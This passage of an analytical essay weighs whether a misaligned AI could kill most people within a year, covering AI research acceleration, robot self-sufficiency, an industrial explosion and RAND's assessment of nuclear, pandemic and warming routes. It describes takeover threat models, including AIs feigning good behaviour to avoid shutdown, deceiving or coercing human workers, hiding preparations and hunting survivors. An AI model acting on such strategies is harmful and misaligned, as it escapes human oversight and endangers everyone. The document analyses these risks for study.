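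He expects AI to spread through the economy more slowly, because employers have to adapt it to particular jobs and regulators may delay it. Personal computers took about 20 years to reach most of the jobs where they were useful. So in most of the futures he imagines, superhuman AI exists before human-level AI has finished spreading.

If an AI system became more capable than people before AI had spread through the economy, people would have little experience of its faults. But they would still run most of the physical economy, and the system would have to act through them. If AI spread first, people would have years to observe its failures, but it would already be running much of what they depend on.

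Alexander defines the point of no return as the moment when humans would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. The AI might be able to kill everyone immediately, or it might control so much of the government and economy that people could no longer organise against it. In the second case the killing could still be decades away, so his estimate of a 25% chance of reaching this point within three years is not an estimate of how likely robots are to exterminate humanity within a year.

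### Large numbers of human-level AIs

Holden Karnofsky argues that AI could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has just trained one can use the same computers to run many copies. He imagines an AI that arrives around 2036 and can do anything a remote worker can. Using Ajeya Cotra's estimates of computing costs, he calculates that the computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could also earn money to pay for more computers.

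The numbers in 2026 were far smaller. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic analysed more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at once on its internal platform. AI agents were also behind several high-profile hacking incidents that year, according to The Indian Express, so their ability to hack is already a practical concern.

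Karnofsky argues that the AIs could avoid being switched off by behaving well until they had secured computers that people couldn't easily reach, perhaps with the help of human allies. His argument assumes, as he acknowledges, that the AIs would coordinate against people. Copies of one model might do so fairly easily, but systems from rival companies could have conflicting goals, and some might report the others. Several hundred million AIs would be much less dangerous if half of them were helping humans, and even if they all united, they would depend on human workers unless they had enough robots.

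### Evidence from 2026

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models, describes how much AI speeds up AI research as the indicator most relevant to rapid gains. It suggests that forecasts of slow progress would need revision if AI substantially automated more than half of that research. Infobae reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, its AI model Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development since August 2026 and taken part in over 90% of it. Leading research may not mean automating it, so these figures are only roughly comparable with the report's threshold.

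OpenAI's agents also became much more useful during the year. In October they completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) breaks these results down by type of work and shows that the agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 25% of those to write code for running finished models.

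A Russian news article about the study, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better models may not explain all of the improvement. The main ideas behind OpenAI's latest models also still came mostly from people. The article reports that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year on a capability index since August 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimates a gain of 14 points a year since late 2024, which suggests only a modest acceleration.

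The evidence from Anthropic points to a larger speed-up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, with considerable uncertainty. The speed-up is 1.9 times on Anthropic's benchmark index, but only 1.4 times when the calculation includes other developers' models.

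Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

The Indian Express reports that staff using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Overall progress only doubled, perhaps because these informal self-reports are exaggerated, or because some of the work did not speed up and held back the rest. For example, if AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the other 45% unchanged, the whole would go about twice as fast.

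A single doubling of the pace doesn't show whether d/s is above or below 1, because AI would speed up research when it first became useful whether or not the gains then compounded. Hanson has argued that faster minds might give only a one-time boost. A second doubling that took less time than the first would be better evidence of a runaway loop. METR saw no major bottleneck to further progress over the next twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the assessment, quotes Benjamin Todd's projection that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and come close to fully automating it by the end of that year, but he extrapolates a long way from a short trend.

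Agents did much worse when they had to direct the research themselves. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The original authors rejected both results. The agents proposed some impressive directions but dropped them after tests on poor data, and they responded to criticism mostly by adding caveats. Two cases are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers they were judging. Still, if agents can carry out experiments but choose them badly, the need for human judgment will limit the speed of the loop until agents choose better.

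A shortage of chips may limit AI progress less than many people assumed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that recent gains in capability have come mostly from better methods rather than more computing power. He reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article by the Chinese outlet IT之家, cites his comparison of OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3. The three models have almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on the capability index. Reinforcement learning after that stage can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss.

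Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, presumably because researchers need it to test new methods. Karnofsky's calculation also gives fewer copies if training runs are smaller. If one copy working at human speed needed 10¹² operations a second (an invented figure), 10²⁶ operations would be enough to run about three million copies for a year instead of several hundred million.

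If training took less computing power, an AI could improve quickly without a giant new data centre, but rivals could also catch up more easily, so one system would be less able to pull as far ahead as Yudkowsky fears. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worries that international agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters could miss dangerous systems trained on smaller ones. A reply points out that Kaplan's figure covers most of the year's Claude models, so the most capable ones may have used more.

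## Whether machines could keep running without people

An AI system capable enough to take over would still run on chips, which need electricity, cooling and spare parts. In 2026, people supply all of these. If the system killed the miners, technicians and power workers it relied on, the power would fail and the system would stop. An AI that plans ahead and has goals that depend on its continuing to run therefore has a reason not to kill everyone until machines can do that work. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, list the ability to keep operating without humans among the requirements for an AI to cause human extinction.

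An AI that doesn't need to survive would not have this reason to keep people alive. It might have a goal it could finish before the power failed, although Ord's account of reward-seeking machines suggests that such goals are rare. An AI might also overestimate its robots, kill everyone, and only then discover that it had no way to replace a burnt-out transformer. That mistake would destroy the AI as well.

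A more important exception is a system that keeps the workers it needs. In a January 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cotra, who now works at METR, says AI systems could manipulate or force some people into building what they require. She also thinks AI could plausibly hold power securely while humans still did important physical work. The one-year scenario requires only that most people die. If AI needed 40 million workers, it could in principle spare all of them and kill 99.5% of humanity. Dependence on human labour is therefore a strong argument against rapid extinction but a much weaker one against rapid mass death. It would still make mass death harder to carry out, because the AI would have to spare the workers it needed while killing everyone else, then feed them and keep them working after nearly everyone they knew had died.

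### How long until AI doesn't need people

Cotra calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The population includes its physical infrastructure, such as chips, power plants, mines and robots. To avoid shutting down, the AIs would have to repair that infrastructure constantly. They could grow at first by making their software more efficient, to fit more copies onto the same chips. Later they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct buildings and power sources for the chips.

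This condition is stricter than the one-year scenario requires. To stay in control for the first year, an AI would have to keep its existing chips running, but it could put off making new ones. The definition also depends on what people have built. An AI might have the skill to run every power plant through robots and still lose the grid if nobody had built the robots.

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, disagrees. He puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, gives a median estimate of 50 years, and sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. They explain their reasons in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation published by the magazine Asterisk.

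His main reason is that machines in the physical world take longer to spread than people expect. Six years earlier he had watched Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunch along pavements at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still not everywhere, and he can't say exactly why. He expects it would take another 10 to 20 years to go from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots, and he doesn't think the prototype exists yet.

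Cotra replies that companies already make humanoid robots by the thousand, and she suspects that their software limits their usefulness more than their bodies do. If she is right, better software could suddenly make existing robots useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate, especially the hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, which is harder for a robot than dancing. He concedes that hands might matter less if robots became cheap and reliable, since people could redesign other machines to have bigger knobs.

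He considers repair at least as important. A human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. A robot whose elbow motor wears out every week isn't worth buying, however clever its software is. The problem would be worse for an AI without people, because it would need other robots to make the repairs, and those would break down too.

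The two also disagree about specialised machines. Lee expects companies to keep choosing robots bolted to a factory floor over humanoids, because the fixed robots are cheaper and last longer. Such machines could do 95% to 99% of a job while a person carried parts to them, unloaded the truck or fixed breakdowns. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the rest, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together after programmers had spent decades automating arithmetic and chess separately. An economy that followed Lee's path could be extremely productive and still collapse if people were no longer there to do the last 1% of the work.

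Knowledge that nobody has written down could be another obstacle. Lee imagines that every employee of the semiconductor industry disappears while the machines and textbooks remain, and thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. Cotra answers that companies will already have trained AI on this work, because demand for chips makes it profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could learn the rest from textbooks and trial and error. Her answer is convincing for chip factories, which are valuable enough to justify the effort, but less so for the thousands of less profitable suppliers those factories depend on. When the interviewer, Clara Collier, raised this problem, Cotra's reply again relied on general-purpose robots.

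Cotra proposes an easier milestone, in which AI runs everything but still uses a small number of unskilled people who wear cameras and follow instructions through earpieces. She thinks the number might fall to thousands. Lee agrees that this could become possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but he thinks it would take tens of millions of people because the work is scattered. For example, a mine in Chile that needs a person for 1% of its tasks still needs someone on site.

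Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems. Nobody seems to have made a careful count, and she would like someone to do so by tracing the whole chain of production. For the one-year scenario, this number matters more than the date of complete self-sufficiency. An AI that needed tens of millions of people would have to control a workforce the size of a large country's, but if it needed only a few thousand, it could manage with a small group of coerced people or willing collaborators.

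### What robots could do in late 2026

Cotra said she would expect a later date if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next two or three years, while Lee would expect an earlier one if humanoid robots rapidly became more numerous, cheaper and easier to repair.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, an AI model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) describes a pilot on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 succeeded 96% of the time at taking metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placing them in trays in the order each car required.

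One failure in 25 is tolerable when a worker can step in, but without people the robots would have to correct every failure themselves. Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, expects the last 4% to be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. The model also runs on cloud servers, so if the data centre failed, robots of this kind would lose their controller and be unable to repair the data centre.

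Results with five-fingered hands support Lee. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives figures for the version before 2.5. A humanoid with such hands scored 92% at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36% at screwing one in, and 32% at a dustpan task. Machines with two-fingered grippers scored 74% to 90% on a different set of tasks. DeepMind says version 2.5 raised success rates by 30% to 100%, depending on the task, but even doubling the 36% score would bring it only to 72%.

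General-purpose language models can now control robots too, with similar weaknesses. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had nine of them write code to direct a simulated humanoid through ten household and industrial tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. All nine models could steer the robot through a warehouse, and Astra could play a toy piano. But none got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in the rack in total. Whenever the robot lifted a box onto a shelf, it pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. The simulated hands had three fingers each, so it is unclear whether the hands or the models caused these failures.

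An experiment by another group, Robocurve, is better evidence for Cotra's view that control is the bottleneck. The researchers asked Astra to stand three bottles upright using real robot arms. With the original control software, it succeeded in five of ten attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. With improved software, the same AI model and arms succeeded in all ten and took four minutes. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the arms could clearly do more than the original software allowed.

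An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, had already surprised roboticists. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, it could specify the exact positions of a robot's gripper, a job that earlier language models usually left to specialised software. But it paused for seconds between movements, which is too slow for most work.

Nobody can reliably measure the overall pace of progress. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* explains that Astra briefly led one benchmark because it was good at tasks that required general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number, and would probably have lost the lead if the test had included a few more tasks that required precision. The article also gives an example of the kind of fault Lee worries about. Some older Agility Robotics robots occasionally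 shut down while crouching because a chip had slowly flexed out of position. Human engineers found that fault, and in a world run by machines, robots would have to find such faults in each other.

### How many robots there are

Factories worldwide operated 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed more than 600,000 during the year, and the federation forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029. Most industrial robots are arms that stay in one place and repeat a narrow set of movements, so they couldn't travel to a broken power line and repair it.

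Humanoids are far rarer. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), which carries another of the federation's announcements, puts worldwide sales at about 7,000 full-size machines in 2025 and adds that many uses still require a person to control the robot remotely. Many of these robots weren't doing productive work. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* reports that research institutions bought some and companies bought others to collect training data. It also cites a Bank of America forecast that manufacturers will ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030.

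*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, estimates that about 16,000 humanoids were produced in 2025. The federation's figure covers only robots taller than 140 centimetres and excludes consumer and military models, which probably explains much of the gap between the two estimates.

Whichever figure is right, there are too few capable robots to replace tens of millions of workers. Suppose AI starts with 10,000 useful general-purpose robots and needs 100 million, the lower of Lee's two figures. The fleet has to grow 10,000-fold. If it doubles once every T years, the time required is

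t = T × log₂(10,000) ≈ 13.3 × T.

| Time per doubling | Basis | Time from 10,000 to 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 27 days | What a one-year build-up would require | 1 year |
| 6 months | Growth in humanoid production, 2022–2025 | 6.6 years |
| 10 months | Growth in production of four-legged robots, 2022–2025 | 11 years |
| 1 year | Round figure | 13.3 years |
| 2 years | Round figure | 26.6 years |

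A doubling every 27 days is far faster than anything in industrial history. In the fastest wartime case that Denain and Rivière list, American production of synthetic rubber during the Second World War grew 4.65-fold a year, doubling about every five and a half months. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West. A robot fleet on the one-year schedule would have to grow between 100-fold and 1,000-fold in the time it takes to build one Chinese factory.

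Existing factories couldn't supply such growth either, because they would run out of parts. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's current output of reducers would support about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. At 10 million a year with no further growth, reaching 100 million would take ten more years.

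The doubling model also ignores wear. A fleet of 100 million robots that each last five years needs 20 million replacements a year, but if each lasts a week, as in Lee's example, it needs more than 5 billion. The model treats all robots as interchangeable, although a power company can't use a warehouse robot to climb a pylon. The number of robots needed is uncertain too. If 10 million were enough, the fleet would need only ten doublings. Finally, the model doesn't specify who builds the robots. Denain and Rivière assume human managers and workers throughout, and expect production to speed up once capable robots can help build factories and make parts.

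The most important omission is preparation time, which doesn't count toward the one-year limit. Companies could spend 13 years making 100 million robots for profit, and a misaligned AI could then turn against people with its replacement workforce already in place. The 27-day figure applies only to an AI that attacks first and builds robots afterwards. Such an AI would almost certainly have to keep human workers or find a way to maintain itself without ordinary robots.

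### An industrial explosion

Robots could multiply much faster once they did all the work of making more robots. People call this an industrial explosion, by analogy with the intelligence explosion in software. In *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview published by the research organisation Forethought, Damon Binder of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving gives a headline estimate that physical output would double roughly once a year.

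Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates how fast the economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work and its output went back into expansion. The calculation uses American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from every other and what machines and buildings each one holds. It also includes the cost of making the AI and robots. Binder finds that with 2017 production methods, the economy would double about every year, or in somewhat under two years after allowing for construction delays.

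A version with a single product shows why growth could be so fast. Suppose a stock of machines can make r times its own value in new machines each year, after replacing worn-out ones, and the economy reinvests a share s of that output. The stock then doubles every ln 2/(r × s) years. Today s is low because extra machines are no use without extra workers to run them, and the economy consumes about four-fifths of its output. If factories could produce their own workers, s could rise close to 1. Binder finds that an economy reinvesting only half its output would still double every 20 months.

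The start would be slower. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and two more to double again, because power generation is already a large industry and needs a lot of capital. But robot production rises from near zero to tens of millions within a few years, much faster than one doubling a year from 10,000, because the existing economy builds the first robots and they don't have to build the rest. Investors would have a strong incentive to pay for the robots, because a $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would earn back its price in six weeks.

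Binder doesn't think robot bodies are the obstacle. For decades people have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material, build structures under water and perform surgery, and amputees have farmed and welded with two-pronged hooks that have no sense of touch. So a crude hand can do skilled work if a good enough mind controls it. This is a good answer to Lee's point about hands but not to the one about repair, because human technicians maintained all of those machines.

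The doubling time also can't show when AI will become self-sufficient, because Binder assumes complete automation from the start. Lee could accept all of Binder's figures and still think complete automation was 50 years away.

Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone released from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. If an AI killed everyone at that stage, the tasks that people still did would stop, and much of the other work would soon stop too. An industrial explosion could therefore be well under way while killing everyone would still be suicidal for the AI. Killing most people might not be, because keeping one worker in 20 would mean sparing fewer than 200 million people, about 2% of humanity.

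### Living and microscopic machines

Cotra describes a second route that might not need factories full of robots. In it, superintelligent systems direct people and robots in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She imagines that AI might eventually run inside something like bacteria, which would replicate within hours using abundant elements such as carbon and oxygen.

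The speed of growth would not be an obstacle on that route. A bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram, so growing from one to a million tonnes takes about 80 doublings, or ten days at three hours each. Real bacteria can divide faster under good conditions, but they soon run out of food, and artificial ones would face the same limit. A million tonnes of microbes would also be useless to an AI unless they could do something such as generate power or compute.

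A comment under *The industrial explosion*, a LessWrong post, proposes engineered creatures that multiply as fast as fruit flies, which can double their total mass every one to three days. At that rate, the creatures' total mass would grow 10,000-fold in 13 to 40 days, without a worldwide supply chain. They would then merge, through a process like metamorphosis, into large biological robots that build ordinary mines and factories. Only the growth rate has a precedent in nature, and nobody knows how to design an animal that merges with others and then follows instructions to build a mine.

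Lee accepts that enough intelligent AI would probably find a way to keep machines running without people, but he thinks this could require an entirely different kind of technology that takes decades to develop. Cotra finds it hard to justify giving a faster result a very low probability. They disagree about how much an AI far more intelligent than any human could work out by thinking, and how much would still depend on slow experiments with real materials. No current AI is close enough to that level to test either view.

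If Cotra is right, this route would also give much less warning. Tens of millions of new robots would show up in sales figures and factory construction years in advance, but one laboratory could develop self-copying machines without affecting either.

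## Whether most people could be killed within a year

An AI system that could keep itself running, with robots or captive workers, would still need a way to kill more than four billion people in twelve months. RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, assesses the possible means against a harder task, killing every human being, but sets no deadline. Some of its reassuring findings are much less reassuring if only half of humanity has to die. Its most alarming finding has little bearing on the one-year scenario, because the killing would take more than a year.

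### The RAND study

The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that there is no scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They looked for a counterexample in nuclear war, disease and climate change, which people often call existential dangers. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, as Vermeer explains in Scientific American.

They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions couldn't reach everyone, because people are too numerous and too widely spread. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland.

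Disease was harder to dismiss. Vermeer thinks an attacker could probably achieve a lethality close to 100%, but some communities would cut themselves off, and the AI would have to reach each one separately. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's conclusion that the team could neither determine whether this was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

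Deliberate warming of the planet came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary carbon dioxide emissions would leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles. But industry can make far more powerful greenhouse gases that last for centuries, and Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them would leave no habitable region. Vermeer and colleagues call this a true extinction threat, although they were unsure what AI would contribute to it.

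None of these extinctions could happen by accident, in the team's view. An AI would need four things, and its attempt would fail if it lacked any of them:

- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
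- the ability to keep running without human maintainers, because it would have to go on pursuing survivors after society had collapsed.

The first and last requirements are weaker in the one-year scenario. An AI might kill most people only to remove those who could resist it, without aiming at extinction, and it could spare the workers it still needed. It would still have to control something capable of killing billions, and it would have to prepare in secret, but only until its first open act.

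### Nuclear war

Nuclear explosions kill quickly, but in the worst estimates most deaths come from hunger. Smoke from burning cities rises into the stratosphere, where no rain can wash it out. According to *Public health and nuclear winter*, it stays there for several years and blocks enough sunlight to cool the surface and ruin harvests. The review *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites an estimate by Xia and colleagues that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people. It also cites Reisner and colleagues, who expect less soot and a milder outcome.

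Five billion deaths would be well over half of humanity, but about four-fifths of them would have to come within twelve months to reach the one-year scenario's threshold of 4.1 billion. Stored food would delay some of the deaths into later years. Nuclear war could therefore kill most people within a year only if the more pessimistic climate models are right and the famine is fast. The war would also destroy power stations and factories that the AI might need.

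AI would first have to get the weapons launched. Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* reports RAND's conclusion that safeguards in command systems "at present" prevent AI from causing the weapons to be used, but that this could change if governments gave AI a part in launch decisions or if it gained unauthorised access. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, points out that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian nuclear facilities, had to enter on a USB drive, but this only partly supports her point because the worm did get in. An AI would need human help to get past the physical separation, and finding such help is one of the abilities RAND already assumes it would need.

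### Disease

A pandemic fits the one-year limit better. It could spread around the world in months and would leave buildings and machines intact. The share of humanity it killed would be

share killed = share infected × share of the infected who die.

A disease that infected 80% of people and killed 65% of those infected would kill 52% of humanity, just enough for the one-year scenario. For extinction, both rates would have to be 100%.

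No known pandemic has come close to killing half of humanity. ÓhÉigeartaigh puts the death toll of the 1918 influenza at 1% to 5% of the world's population. Diseases that European colonists brought to the Americas killed about 90% of the indigenous population, but this took generations, and the population had no previous exposure to them. These cases set no firm limit on what a deliberate attack could do, because natural diseases do not evolve to kill as many people as possible.

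Experts disagree about the risk from engineered diseases. The same review cites one paper that calls the chance of extinction from them "extremely low", while Toby Ord puts the risk at 1 in 30 over the coming century. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses forecasts from the 2022 tournament to calculate the chance that a genetically engineered pandemic, if one occurred, would end in extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The result is 0.2% for the superforecasters and 3.9% for the experts. These figures average over every kind of engineered pandemic the forecasters had in mind, probably including accidents, so an attack by a very capable AI could be deadlier than the average. They also don't cover the chance that such a pandemic would kill more than half of humanity, which must be at least as high as the chance of extinction and could be much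 higher.

Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who also trained in microbiology, doubts that an AI could get that far. In a CNN report carried by Scripps News, he compares the laboratory work to building with Lego without instructions, because many steps must happen in the right order and under the right conditions, and one mistake can ruin the result. He argues that if a good design were enough, developing drugs would be easy. He also notes that blueprints for chemical weapons are openly available, but the weapons are rare because laws and police control the materials.

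Thomas Larsen, one of the writers of AI 2027, answers that the AI could trick a person into doing the work, since scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run. Nate Soares, the other co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that it might use an automated laboratory instead. Neither answer removes Xing's difficulty, because a deceived scientist and a robot can both fail at the lab work. The AI might still overcome it by trying for years before it first acts openly. But each further year would give people more chances to notice, and the supply controls Xing describes would make each new attempt riskier.

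Xing's objection is therefore strongest against a hurried attack by an AI that has only recently become capable, and weaker if AI already runs much of the world's laboratory research with little supervision.

### Warming and the collapse of supplies

Engineered warming is probably far too slow for the one-year scenario. Even if an AI had made the gases before its first open act, much of the warming would come years or decades after their release, because the oceans absorb heat slowly. People would have time to move, store food and attack the factories. RAND found engineered warming the clearest route to extinction, but it is the least useful of the three methods within a year.

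A breakdown of food, water and power supplies could kill more people than the attack that caused it. Cities depend on continuous deliveries and "quickly become death traps" in a catastrophe, according to *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which regions would cope best. If an attack killed 35% of humanity directly, the total would pass half if the breakdown killed just under a quarter of the survivors before the year ended.

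It might not do so that quickly. In 2020, Luisa Rodriguez studied whether the collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction. She suspects that if a catastrophe killed half of humanity but left roads, buildings and the climate undamaged, the four billion survivors would keep essential systems working in at least some regions. But one expert told her that some specialists expect the world economy to collapse once 40% of people have died or stopped working.

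If all the systems failed, she expects several billion people to get by at first on food already in shops and storage. After a period of hoarding and violence, the remaining supplies would keep a smaller number alive for one to ten years. Tens of millions would then survive indefinitely by farming, hunting and gathering. On this account, a collapse could eventually kill more than 95% of those who survived the original attack, but an unknown share of those deaths would come after the one-year deadline.

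An AI could also combine methods, as the RAND authors acknowledge, and each method would then need to kill fewer people. If one killed 30% of people and a second killed 30% of the survivors, 51% would die in total. The AI would have to carry out both without losing control of either or destroying what it needed to stay in power.

### From most people to everyone

Killing half of humanity would leave 4.1 billion people, and reducing them to a single person would take about 32 more halvings. The table shows how many of 8.2 billion people would survive in each case, and how likely Rodriguez thinks humanity would then be to die out within about a generation. Her judgements also depend on damage to the climate and infrastructure, which she assumes would be severe in the 90% and 99.99% cases.

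| Share killed | Survivors | Rodriguez's view of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.1 billion | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 820 million | Very unlikely |
| 99% | 82 million | Not given |
| 99.9% | 8.2 million | Not given |
| 99.99% | 820,000 | Fairly unlikely |
| 99.999% | 82,000 | Passes 50% between this row and the next |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 | |

Killing 99.99% of people would still leave about 820,000 alive. Rodriguez estimates that 100 to 1,000 people could be enough to repopulate the Earth if the sexes were reasonably balanced.

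Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish a population that can no longer reproduce itself from one that has died out. A few thousand scattered survivors might be unable to sustain the species but still live for decades, so extinction within the year would require something to kill them too.

Isolation protects survivors because it separates their fates. A drought that destroys one group has no effect on another a thousand kilometres away. Rodriguez gives the example of 8 million survivors living in 800 groups of 10,000. If each group had a 99% chance of dying out, and the groups' fates were independent, the chance of losing all of them would be

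0.99⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 people and the same 99% chance for each, it would be 45%. The number of separate groups therefore matters a great deal, as well as the number of people.

Rodriguez warns that the calculation underestimates the risk if the groups' fates are linked. An AI hunting survivors would link them because, unlike a drought, it could use what it learned about how one group had hidden to find others that had done the same. Still, it would have to be extremely reliable to kill everyone. If it had a 99% chance of finding and killing each of the 800 groups, it would miss eight on average, leaving 80,000 people alive. To have an even chance of missing none, it would need a success rate of about 99.9% per group.

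Some of the groups would be very large. The regional study finds that big, remote islands such as New Zealand and Australia are good refuges because they can close their borders and the surrounding sea moderates their climate. They might run short of fuel and medicine. According to *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands*, climate models suggest that these islands might also suffer less than northern countries after a nuclear war. Together, the two countries have about 33 million inhabitants. If all of them survived and everyone else on Earth died, the death toll would be 99.6%, far more than the one-year scenario requires but well short of extinction.

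Robots would make the most difference in the search for survivors. RAND concluded that an AI would need either human helpers or generally capable robots to act in the physical world. Human helpers could catch the disease, and many would probably stop helping once they understood what was happening. Robots such as the drones in AI 2027 could enter contaminated or remote places and keep searching as long as they had power and spare parts.

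The robot version requires robots to do most of the killing, so they would have to kill more than 2 billion people in a year, or about 5.6 million a day. A million robots would each have to kill five or six people every day while the rest of humanity hid or fought back. Since disease or famine could kill far more people with far fewer machines, the robot version is much less likely than the one-year scenario as a whole.

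### Means that nobody has thought of

A superintelligence might find a way to kill people other than the three RAND examined. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes this argument in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* by comparing humans to chimpanzees, which probably couldn't list the ways humans might wipe them out. Soares likewise thinks the details are beside the point. He worries about an AI that could start with almost nothing and develop weapons more advanced than any that exist now.

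Xing calls this kind of reasoning "handwaving" and wants a chain of physical evidence before governments base policy on it. Khlaaf objects that nobody can test a prediction that leaves out the mechanism. Both complaints are fair, but they don't show that the danger is small. A list of known weapons can't set an upper limit on the risk from an AI that invents new ones, so RAND's findings apply best to systems that are not far beyond human ability. Russell's comparison gives no probability and no indication of whether an unknown method would take a month or a century.

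### Control before killing

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns for more attention to such risks, thinks RAND made a more basic mistake. People who seize power by force usually show enough strength to make further resistance seem pointless, and rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that gained control in a similar way could later kill everyone by any method and over any length of time.

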